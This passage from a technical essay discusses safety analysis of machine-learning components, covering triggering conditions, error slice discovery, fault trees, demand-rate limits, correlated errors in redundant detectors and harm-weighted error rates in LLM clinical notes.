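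The condition is also useful because the car can recognise it without the detector. The car can calculate where the sun is from the time, its location and its heading, so it could slow down before the detector misses anyone. Darkness or heavy rain would be similarly easy to recognise. The car could not recognise "pedestrian in dark clothes" this way, because it would have to see the pedestrian first.

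### Finding the conditions

The simplest way to find such conditions is to ask experts. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), a manufacturer following ISO 21448 defines where and when the system should work, lists possible triggering conditions, and turns them into test scenarios. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) states that no mature method exists for identifying these conditions systematically, and proposes a framework that records how scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres depend on each other.

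The computer vision checklist by Zendel and colleagues is a list of this kind. The hazards that experts marked on indoor images roughly doubled the error rate at most, so they were far weaker causes than low sun was in the invented example.

A second approach is to measure the error rate in subgroups. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start with properties that matter to safety experts, such as clothing colour or how much of a pedestrian is hidden. They then use an algorithm to search for combinations of these properties with high error rates. They argue that developers can act on a clearly described subgroup because they know what new images to collect.

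Few image collections record such properties, so Gannamaneni and colleagues use CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, to label them automatically. But CLIP makes mistakes, and these can hide a weakness. If $S$ means that the sun really is low, $C$ that the label says so, and $e$ that the detector makes an error, then

$$p(e \mid C) = p_C\,p(e \mid C, S) + (1 - p_C)\,p(e \mid C, \neg S)$$

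where $p_C$ is the share of "low sun" labels that are correct. If half the labels are correct, the 90% miss rate in low sun appears as 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 45%. If only a tenth are correct, it appears as 9%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this calculation to estimate the true rate. The simple version assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, but their experiments showed that the errors are sometimes related. For example, both models may make errors on a pedestrian who is mostly hidden.

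A search through many subgroups will also find weak ones by chance. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians everywhere, and a tester divides 10,000 independent encounters into 200 groups of 50. About three of the groups will have at least three misses, a miss rate of 6% or more. A team that entered these groups as causes would be recording noise. The tester can avoid this by checking each group again on new recordings.

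### Searching without a list

Automatic discovery methods look for weak subgroups that nobody listed in advance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines such a subgroup, or error slice, by two requirements. Its average loss must exceed the overall average by a set margin $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S = 1] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong an output is, and $S = 1$ means that an input belongs to the subgroup. The subgroup must also be coherent, meaning that its members resemble each other. Without this requirement, a method could return the set of all misclassified images as a subgroup.

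*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) uses a model that first predicts properties people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the answer from them. The method groups misclassified images with similar predicted properties. To explain a group, it changes one predicted property at a time and checks which changes would move images out of the group.

They tested the method on image sets with known weak groups and compared it with other methods, including the earlier Domino. The middle columns of the table show the percentage of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that came from the matching known group. The last column shows this percentage for the whole discovered group. Each figure is an average over the two known groups in that image set.

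| Image set | One known weak group | Domino, ten most typical | CB-SLICE, ten most typical | CB-SLICE, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds over water | 62% | 83% | 76% |
| CelebA | Men with blond hair | 64% | 84% | 66% |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors | 86% | 91% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum | Two ones that are not red | 41% | 100% | 95% |

These are good results, but the test is easier than a HAZOP team's task. Konforti and colleagues knew the weak groups beforehand and matched each to the most similar discovered group. Without that knowledge, a team with a new detector would have to decide which discovered groups were meaningful. The percentages also don't show what share of all the model's errors belongs to a nameable group. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some discovered groups are noise.

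Even a correctly identified condition can leave much unexplained. The model classified about 80% of the land birds over water correctly, so the background alone did not determine whether it failed. Konforti and colleagues traced some of the remaining errors to size. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, and the model wrongly predicted "medium size" for some land birds. A water background and a wrong size prediction together explained these errors better than the background alone.

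A model can also have too many weak conditions for a worksheet. *FailureAtlas* (2025) explored 439,467 combinations of objects and attributes for SD1.5, a text-to-image model, and found 247,430 on which it performed poorly. One was simply "screwdriver". When more than half of the conditions tested are weak, the model is unreliable in general, and a longer list of triggering conditions would not help the team much.

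### Causes that only raise a probability

A dead camera makes the detector miss every pedestrian. Darkness is a much weaker cause. In the earlier example, the detector missed pedestrians in 0.5% of frames by day and 3% after dark. Because it worked correctly in 97% of night frames and missed some pedestrians in daylight, darkness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a miss.

A team can still estimate how many of the night misses go beyond the daytime rate. If $\lambda_c$ is the error rate under a condition and $\lambda_0$ the rate without it, the excess share is

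$$\frac{\lambda_c - \lambda_0}{\lambda_c}$$

The share of misses in excess of the baseline rate is (3 − 0.5)/3, or 83%, for darkness and 99.9% for low sun. About five out of six night misses would not have occurred at the daytime rate, but nobody can tell which ones. The calculation assumes that day and night frames are otherwise alike. If more pedestrians wear dark clothes at night, some of the excess comes from the clothes.

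Many conditions also vary in strength. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises methods that place every input either inside or outside a subgroup, and defines a weakness as systematic if errors increase as the condition holds more strongly. If low sun causes misses, the detector should miss more pedestrians when the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon than when it is at 15 degrees. This pattern would be better evidence than a single comparison between "low sun" and "other".

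A Bayesian network can represent causes that raise a probability without making the effect certain. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table at each variable that gives its probability for every combination of the variables leading into it. A network for low sun needs only two variables and three numbers: a 1% probability of low sun, and miss rates of 90% with it and 0.1% without it. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a miss occurred in low sun:

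$$P(\text{low sun} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.90$$

This matches the count of 900 misses out of 999. A tester could measure all three numbers from labelled recordings.

The network that Qi and colleagues sketch for HILLS, their three-level version of HAZOP, is harder to fill in. The published fragment covers security threats, such as an attacker tampering with the training data, and links each threat to its causes and each cause to its mitigations. Its probabilities are invented, and Qi and colleagues write that real ones would have to come from system knowledge and expert judgement. They also find some of the concepts too abstract to express as variables.

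The arrows in the fragment run from a threat to its causes, and Qi and colleagues suggest assigning a probability of 100% to a threat with no incoming arrows. A team could use such a network to estimate how likely each cause is once an attack has occurred, but not how likely the attack is. To estimate error rates, the team would need arrows in the other direction, from conditions to wrong outputs.

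Even measured probabilities could still leave gaps in the table. With ten yes-or-no conditions leading directly to a miss, the full table has 1,024 rows. Testers may have no recordings for many of these combinations, such as fog, low sun and a scratched lens.

### "Non-robust model" as a cause

Mercolli and colleagues entered a learned component's weakness directly in the cause column of a failure modes and effects analysis. They studied a simplified hospital workflow in which a model analyses scans and doctors then interpret its output. They listed three causes for the failure "faulty model prediction" and scored each from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection.

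| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The occurrence score for "non-robust model" is low because the analysts did not expect anyone to alter the scans deliberately. The severity score is high because a missed tumour could lead to the wrong treatment, and the detection score is the maximum because the mistake might go unnoticed. The analysts knew nothing about the model's robustness, so they assumed the worst case.

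The entry is useful because it makes the team look at the model. Its scores multiply to 240, compared with 5 for the hardware, which gives the hospital a reason to test the model regularly with its own scans, as Mercolli and colleagues recommend. They also warn that the scores are subjective, that nobody should reuse them, and that their product may not reflect the true risk.

It is less clear what the occurrence score of 3 measures. A model's lack of robustness is always present, unlike a hardware failure, which occurs at a certain time. Only some scans expose the weakness, and the row does not describe those scans. In ISO's terms, the entry is an insufficiency without a triggering condition. If the hospital found that the model failed on scans taken with a low radiation dose, it could count those scans and base the score on their frequency.

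The occurrence scores in the analysis also seem imprecise. In the next step of the workflow, "faulty ML output" is listed as a cause of misinterpretation with an occurrence score of 6, although none of the three causes of a faulty output scored above 3.

### Whether "insufficient data" explains anything

Critics could object that "insufficient data" fits every error. For almost any missed pedestrian, training on enough similar images would probably have prevented the miss. The team could therefore never find out that the entry was wrong, and the developers would not know which images to collect. "Pump failure" is also broad, but an operator can check whether the pump is running.

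The objection holds equally for the bare phrase and for "lack of generalization", but it is much weaker against an entry that names the missing data. *HiBug2* (2025) describes an image classifier that performed poorly on sitting white teddy bears. After further training on just 20 such images, its accuracy improved significantly on that group and also improved on other weak groups that overlapped with it.

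"Too few images of white, sitting teddy bears" is therefore an entry that developers can test and act on. To check whether the kind of image matters, they could train a second copy of the classifier on 20 images chosen at random. If both copies improved equally on the teddy bears, the entry would be wrong. Counting the training images can also provide evidence. Konforti and colleagues traced one group of errors on faces to a rare combination of features, which occurred in about 1.5% of cases for men and 22% for women.

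More images may not help even when the team has found the right condition. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) studies models that answer questions about driving scenes, using simple classifiers, called probes, to test whether a model's internal signals contain the answer. In some cases the probe was more accurate than the model, which had picked up the visual information but had not used it properly. The paper calls this a cognitive failure. It might require a different way of training, whereas a perceptual failure, where the information is missing, might require a better image-processing stage. An entry of "insufficient data" in the cause column would not distinguish between the two.

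A team could make its entries testable by splitting the cause column in two and adding the rates from the low-sun example.

| Deviation | Insufficiency | Triggering condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | Few training images with the sun in view | Sun low and ahead of the car | 1% | 90% | Collect such images; slow down in low sun |
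| No detection | Not identified | None identified | 99% | 0.1% | Add protection that does not depend on the cause |

The "none identified" row still accounts for 99 misses in 100,000 encounters. DOE's team could close such a row on the chlorination worksheet because it had no reason to expect the deviation. Here the deviation is certain to happen, and the team knows roughly how often, so the row must stay open. If testers later find another condition, such as pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, they can give it its own row and subtract its misses from the 99.

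## From an error rate to the frequency of a harmful event

The "no detection" row gives the consequences of a missed pedestrian as "the car does not brake; possible collision". The detector misses 360 frames for every hour a pedestrian is in view, but not every missed frame leads to a collision. To estimate how many collisions to expect, the team needs numbers that the worksheet has no columns for.

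A simple version of the calculation multiplies three of them:

$$F = D \times q \times s$$

$F$ is the number of collisions per hour. $D$ is the number of times per hour that a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car has to brake. $q$ is the probability that, on one such occasion, the detector makes an error that matters and repeats it for long enough to matter. $s$ is the probability that nothing else, such as the driver, prevents the collision. The error rate $\lambda$ influences $q$ but does not appear in the formula, and two detectors with the same error rate can have very different values of $q$.

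### From a worksheet row to a fault tree

Dong and colleagues add two steps after the HAZOP of their underwater vehicle. The row for a wrong value from the object detector has one cause, misclassification, and several consequences. Other rows can also have several causes, which makes such rows difficult to turn directly into a fault tree. They therefore first write event chains, each linking one cause to one consequence through the events in between. One chain starts when the detector misclassifies an asset, passes through the vehicle's other software, and ends when the vehicle comes closer to the asset than the minimum safe distance.

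When several chains end in the same event, the analyst merges them into a fault tree with that event at the top and a logic gate wherever chains meet. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the events below it occurs, while an AND gate requires all of them. The event at the start of each chain, whether a misclassification or a propeller failure, becomes a basic event with its own probability.

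*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of the top event:

$$U = \sum_{b \in C} \; \prod_{v} \; p_v^{\,b_v} (1 - p_v)^{1 - b_v}$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of basic event $v$, and $b$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which basic events occur. The set $C$ contains every list that leads to the top event. The formula calculates the probability of each list in $C$ and adds up these probabilities.

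Take a small invented tree for an encounter with a pedestrian. The car hits the pedestrian if the driver fails to brake in time, with a probability of 0.1, and either the detector fails, with a probability of 0.01, or the camera is dead, with a probability of 0.001. Three combinations lead to a collision:

| Detector fails | Camera dead | Driver fails | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.000999 |
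| No | Yes | Yes | 0.000099 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.000001 |

Their sum is about 1.1 collisions per 1,000 encounters. The formula treats the basic events as independent, on the grounds that the gates already represent any dependence between them. But this small tree has no gate for low sun dazzling both the driver and the camera.

An analyst can also work downwards, starting with a tolerable probability for the top event and dividing it among the basic events. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different divisions until one is practical, and retraining the classifier if it cannot meet its share. But they give no probability for misclassification or for the top event in the vehicle's tree. They suggest setting the overall target to match the average performance of human divers or remote operators. They add that a lack of historical data on that performance may prevent this, and urge the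 industry to collect it.

The misclassification probability is hard to fill in because the units do not match. In a fault tree, $p_v$ is the probability that the basic event occurs at some point during the mission, but Dong and colleagues measure the probability of misclassification per random input. If a detector is wrong on 1% of images, processes ten a second and makes independent errors, it has a 99.8% chance of at least one error within a minute. At least one misclassification is therefore practically certain over a whole mission, so the top event would depend entirely on the other branches. If an analyst entered 0.01 instead, the result would apply to a single image rather than the mission.

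The basic event in the tree has to be rarer and more specific, for example "the detector fails to recognise the pipeline for long enough that the vehicle comes too close". Counting only the misclassifications that affect safety is not enough, because the event also depends on how long they last.

### How often the answer matters

The number of demands, $D$, connects a probability per occasion with a frequency per hour. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, take a formula for this from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people from machinery:

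$$P > 1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

$P$ is the probability that the component's output is within the safe range, $L$ is the highest permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and $D$ is the number of demands per hour. Rearranged, the formula requires that $D(1 - P)$, the expected number of dangerous outputs per hour, stay below $L$. The minimum probability given for SIL 3 is $1 - 2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, or at most one dangerous output in 40 million demands on average. This corresponds to four demands per hour and SIL 3's upper limit of $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour.

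The formula's result depends on what counts as a demand. Suppose the pedestrian detector has to meet the upper limit for SIL 1, $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, and a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 100 hours. If each such encounter is a demand, the detector may fail in one encounter out of 1,000. If every frame containing a pedestrian is a demand, there are 36,000 demands an hour while someone is in view, and the detector may fail in fewer than one frame out of three billion. The limit per frame is far stricter than necessary, since one missed frame is seldom dangerous. The limit per encounter is more sensible, but a tester who has measured only an error rate per frame can't tell whether the detector meets it.

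Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate the method with a component that measures distance with normally distributed errors. To include all but $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ of the outputs, the safe range would have to extend about 5.6 standard deviations to either side of the true distance. If the standard deviation were 10 centimetres, the rest of the machine would have to tolerate errors of up to about 56 centimetres. Like Braband and Schäbe's classifier at SIL 4, the method relies on the far tail of a normal curve.

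The 0.02% limit that Pai uses for the no-entry sign detector already accounts for the number of demands. The safety assessment gives the learned component a limit of 0.04% per flight, then halves it because the aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight.

The situation can change the severity of a failure as well as its frequency. Cima and colleagues assessed a system that uses a neural network to find other aircraft in camera images. They classified the loss of the detection function for two versions of the system, one that advises a pilot and one for an aircraft that flies itself. In the classification below, a "threat" is another aircraft that could cause a collision.

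| Loss of traffic detection | System that advises a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Indicated, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Indicated, threat | Minor | Hazardous |
| Not indicated, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Not indicated, threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

In the advisory system, an undetected loss is graded major when no threat is present and hazardous when one is. For the autonomous aircraft, the loss is hazardous even when no threat is present, because it would then take only one outside event to cause a catastrophe. The grades for the advisory system assume that pilots stay as watchful as they would be without it, which may be optimistic.

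The table works better for a dead camera than for an error rate. A camera can be dead for hours before another aircraft appears, so the analyst can estimate how often the two coincide. If the function is lost without warning for one hour in 10,000, a threat is present for one hour in 1,000, and the two are independent, they coincide for one hour in 10 million.

The rate at which a neural network misses aircraft, by contrast, already assumes that traffic is present, so the "no threat" rows have little bearing on it. The analyst still has to find out what share of the aircraft in view are on a collision course, and whether the network misses those more or less often than the others. Aircraft on a collision course might well be harder to detect, because they hardly move across the image.

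Cima and colleagues write that fault trees for such a system may have to include time, since filtering successive outputs prevents a small error rate from growing as the flight goes on. They removed their fault tree from the public version of the report for confidentiality.

### Five misses in a row

The number of errors needed to cause harm depends on how the rest of the system uses the outputs and how much time is available. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second. The pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. The system has to detect a sign from as far away as 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system has to check its 12 images in that time.

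The system requires six detections, and changing that number also changes the tolerable error rate. From the same limit of 0.02%, Pai calculates that the network may miss the sign in about 9% of images if the system requires seven detections out of 12, in 12% if it requires six, and in 18% if it requires five. Requiring fewer detections makes it easier to confirm a sign that is there, but also makes false warnings more likely. The calculation leaves out false warnings and assumes that errors in successive images are independent.

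The pedestrian detector shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that the car fails to brake in time if the detector misses a pedestrian in five successive frames, or half a second. With an error rate of 1% and independent errors, the probability that it misses all five frames in a given window is

$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

or one in 10 billion.

Now suppose that the misses are concentrated in low sun, as in the earlier breakdown, with a miss rate of 90% in 1% of encounters and 0.1% in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the probability of five misses in a row becomes

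$$0.01 \times 0.9^5 + 0.99 \times 0.001^5 \approx 0.0059$$

or about six in 1,000. This is 59 million times the first answer, from the same error rate. In general, if condition $c$ has probability $P(c)$ and error rate $\lambda_c$, and lasts for the whole window, the probability of $k$ successive misses is

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\lambda_c^{\,k}$$

For $k = 1$, this is the overall error rate. As $k$ increases, the worst conditions come to account for almost all of the total. If harm required nine successive misses instead of five, the first answer would fall to one in $10^{18}$, but the second only to about four in 1,000.

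The second calculation still assumes that frames within a low-sun encounter are independent. It also covers only one window, whereas a ten-second encounter contains 96 overlapping windows of five frames. If all errors were independent, the chance of a run of five misses in such an encounter would be about one in 100 million. In low sun, a run of five takes seven frames to appear on average, so nearly every low-sun encounter will include one. The chance of a run in any given encounter is therefore about one in 100, which is the share of encounters with low sun.

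If a run at any point in the encounter is dangerous, these are the two values of $q$ for the formula at the start. With one encounter every 100 hours and a driver who fails to brake one time in ten, the car would collide once in 100 billion hours if the errors were independent, and once in 100,000 hours if they were concentrated in low sun.

A tester can find the difference without knowing about the sun, by counting how often one miss follows another in labelled film kept in its original order. After one miss, the chance that the next frame is also a miss is 1% for the detector with independent errors and 81% for the other. A tester who shuffles the frames to get a random sample can still measure the error rate, but loses the information needed to calculate the frequency of runs.

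### Misses and false alarms in a braking system

A published safety case allows a similar comparison with test results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image. If the network recognises a pedestrian and further checks confirm the result, the car brakes as hard as it can. The setting is deliberately easy, with a rural road, clear daylight, an overhead sun and at most one pedestrian.

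The team identified two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, the result may well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. They therefore set a much stricter limit on false positives (0.1% of images) than on misses (7%).

One of the further checks, the safety cage, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly. The next table shows results from an independent test on 208,884 images, including pedestrian figures and shapes that the developers had not used in training.

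| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Windows of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The safety case uses two different limits for the last row. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the network must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image, so 1% of sequences may fail. The results use a limit of 3%. The network with the safety cage meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

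The windows are also evidence that misses cluster. Within 80 metres, the network alone missed 210 pedestrians in 158,066 images, or 0.13%. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of windows would have contained two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, about 75 times as high. The simulator had no rain, glare or dirt on the lens, so misses could easily cluster more on a real road.

The test results suggest a reason. The network missed the pedestrian in 165 of the 1,031 images (16%) where the person was partly outside the picture. It also had exactly 165 misses within 50 metres, so probably most or all of the close misses involved people entering or leaving the field of view. Someone who is partly outside the picture in one frame will usually still be partly outside it a tenth of a second later.

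The design of the safety cage can also create runs of misses. Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images contain. This rule makes sense for a traffic cone, but if the cage wrongly rejects a pedestrian even once, the system will ignore that person for the rest of the encounter.

Not every error in the table would be dangerous. A detection counts as a false positive if the network's box overlaps too little with the true outline. With the safety cage in place, the remaining false positives were mostly badly fitting boxes around distant children. Borg and colleagues point out that braking for a child is right even if the box is the wrong size. A fault tree for ghost braking should leave these errors out.

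Correct detection did not always prevent a collision either. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, the system braked at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second. A team that counted only collisions caused by missed detections would leave both out.

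SMIRK's requirements do not give a frequency of harm, because none of them refers to how often pedestrians step in front of the car. Borg and colleagues took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in published guidance on safety cases for machine learning, and checked it by testing. They adapted the limits on misses and false positives from earlier research. Unlike SMIRK's 7% and 0.1%, Pai's requirement for the sign detector can be traced to a limit on failures per flight hour, although one step of the derivation relies on a weak assumption.

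### Weighting errors by their harm

A system with more than one kind of error needs a common measure to compare them. If errors of type $j$ have $D_j$ opportunities per hour, an error rate of $\lambda_j$ and an average harm of $h_j$, the expected harm per hour is

$$H = \sum_j D_j\,\lambda_j\,h_j$$

Among the test images within 80 metres, SMIRK's safety cage removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses. On those images, the cage would therefore reduce total harm only if a false positive was more than nine times as harmful as a miss. If we count only the false positives caused by objects other than pedestrians, about half of the 307, the factor rises to about 17.

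But a pedestrian was present in about 96% of those images. On a real road, radar might detect many more signs, boxes and animals than pedestrians. There would then be more opportunities for ghost braking, and the cage could be worthwhile at a much lower factor. The better design could therefore change even if both error rates stayed the same.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded each error in medical notes by its possible harm. They tested their own system, which uses a language model to write a clinical note from the transcript of a consultation. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and processing steps, each on 25 primary care consultations, which gave 450 notes. Fifty doctors took part in the review, with two checking each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

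A sentence in the note with no basis in the transcript counted as a hallucination. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note counted as an omission. The reviewers marked an error of either kind as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
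| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per sentence checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Which kind of error looks worse depends on the row. The omission rate is more than twice the hallucination rate, but a hallucination is more likely to be major, and the rates of major errors per sentence are almost equal. However, a transcript has nearly four times as many sentences as a note, which creates more opportunities for omissions, so the average note has more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The figures per note are the most useful for a clinic that wants to know what will happen to its patients.

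The averages also combine very different versions of the system. Between two experiments, major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten after the instructions were changed. In another experiment, the model first listed facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, which produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Each count comes from 25 notes, so the fall from four to one could easily be chance, but the increase to 25 is too large to dismiss.

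Asgari and colleagues report that their better versions made fewer major errors than people do when writing notes. They cite estimates that a human note contains at least one error and four omissions on average. These estimates do not separate major errors from minor ones, so the comparison is loose. With the improved instructions, 25 notes contained 84 omissions, major and minor, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly better than the human figure.

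Few other studies have connected errors with harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Without severity grades, a hospital could not tell whether the errors of a system at the high end were dangerous or minor.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a more recent study of stroke treatment, reports both error rates and safety ratings for a single language model and for several working together. The group had lower rates of hallucination (20.6% compared with 33.6%) and omission (24.5% compared with 38.5%). Its average clinical safety score was 4.01, compared with 3.70 for the single model. The study also rated how harmful the outputs were on a three-point scale. The group's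 error rates were more than a third lower, but that alone is not enough to calculate the difference in safety scores.

Grading an error as major does not account for the last factor, $s$. The reviewers in Asgari's study judged what an error could do if it stayed in the note, but a doctor is supposed to read the draft before signing it. Suppose a clinic produces 100 notes a day with the study's average of 0.82 major errors per note. If doctors correct 95% of these errors, about four a day will remain in patients' records, and if they correct half, about 41 will.

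## How much safeguards reduce the risk when errors are correlated

A doctor who corrects 95% of the errors in draft notes leaves one error in 20. Process engineers calculate the effect of safeguards in the same way, multiplying the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails. This is accurate only if each safeguard works as well after the component makes an error as it does on average. Learned components make many of their errors under difficult conditions, which can also impair the safeguards. Low sun that dazzles a car's camera, for example, can also dazzle the driver or a second camera.

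### Layer of protection analysis

After a HAZOP, engineers often study the most serious rows with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They take one cause and one consequence from the worksheet, estimate how often the cause occurs, and list the protection layers that could stop it from leading to the consequence. If the cause occurs $f_0$ times a year and layer $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the frequency of the consequence is

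$$f = f_0 \, p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n$$

Suppose a plant loses its cooling water once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in a million years.

Software can be one of these layers. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, whose software-based protection system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The regulator accepted one in 1,000 after a study found the risk would still be tolerable.

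Not every entry in the safeguards column of a HAZOP counts as a layer. A layer must be able to stop the event by itself, and it must not depend on the cause or on another layer. An alarm and a shutdown that read the same pressure gauge count only once, because a stuck gauge disables both. This rule matters because the exact formula contains conditional probabilities:

$$f = f_0 \; P(L_1 \mid \text{cause}) \; P(L_2 \mid \text{cause}, L_1) \cdots$$

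Here $L_i$ means that layer $i$ fails. LOPA replaces each conditional probability with the layer's average failure probability. Engineers justify this by checking the drawings for shared gauges, valves and power supplies. But two learned detectors with separate cameras, computers and power supplies can still miss the same pedestrian because that pedestrian is hard to see, and the drawings don't show this kind of dependence.

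### Eckhardt and Lee's result

Software engineers encountered correlated errors in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Duplication works for hardware because parts wear out separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, calculated how well it would work for programs.

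They imagined all the programs that teams might write to one specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that fail on the input $x$, which measures how difficult $x$ is. If someone picks two of the programs at random, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the operational profile gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \int \theta(x)^2\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx = \bar{\theta}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

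where $\bar{\theta}$ is the average failure probability and $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is the variance of difficulty across inputs. The square alone is what independence predicts. A variance cannot be negative, so on average the two programs fail together at least as often as that, and exactly as often only if all inputs are equally difficult. The teams need not have spoken to each other or copied anything. Eckhardt and Lee stress that independent development does not imply independent failures.

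The same calculation applies to two pedestrian detectors trained separately on similar data. In the low-sun example, each detector misses 90% of pedestrians in the 1% of frames with low sun ahead and 0.1% in all other frames, or 1% overall. Both miss the pedestrian in

$$0.01 \times 0.9^2 + 0.99 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.0081$$

or about 0.8% of frames. Independence predicts 0.01%. The second detector therefore cuts the share of missed frames by about a fifth, not by a factor of 100. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) has a useful measure for this shortfall, called redundancy effectiveness. It is the share of the improvement expected under independence that the system actually achieves, and for this pair of detectors it is 19%.

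Even 0.8% is optimistic if some low-sun frames are harder than others. In the extreme case, every such detector misses the same 90% of low-sun frames, so adding a second one prevents none of those misses.

Majority voting does even worse. With three detectors, at least two miss the pedestrian in 0.97% of frames, and with five, at least three miss in 0.99%. Going from three to five makes the system slightly worse because most detectors miss the pedestrian in low sun, so a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. If all frames were equally difficult, three detectors would reduce the rate from 1% to 0.03%.

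A safeguard with different weaknesses avoids much of this. If the two components have difficulty functions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar{\theta}_A\,\bar{\theta}_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Suppose a radar misses 10% of pedestrians in any light. Its misses have zero covariance with the camera detector's, so both miss in only 0.1% of frames. The radar alone misses ten times as many pedestrians as the second camera detector, but using it as the safeguard instead reduces joint misses by a factor of about eight.

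### Programs that fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The researchers used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, then ran the 48 that passed an acceptance test on a million random inputs.

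At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different models and languages did not prevent this. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is far too large.

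Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, which averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the single-program total, and without it the single-program average would have been 173. About 68% of the groups had no failures. The rest averaged about 416, close to the maximum of 419. Majority voting removed the mistakes that only one member made but left nearly all of the shared ones.

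### Shared errors between current models

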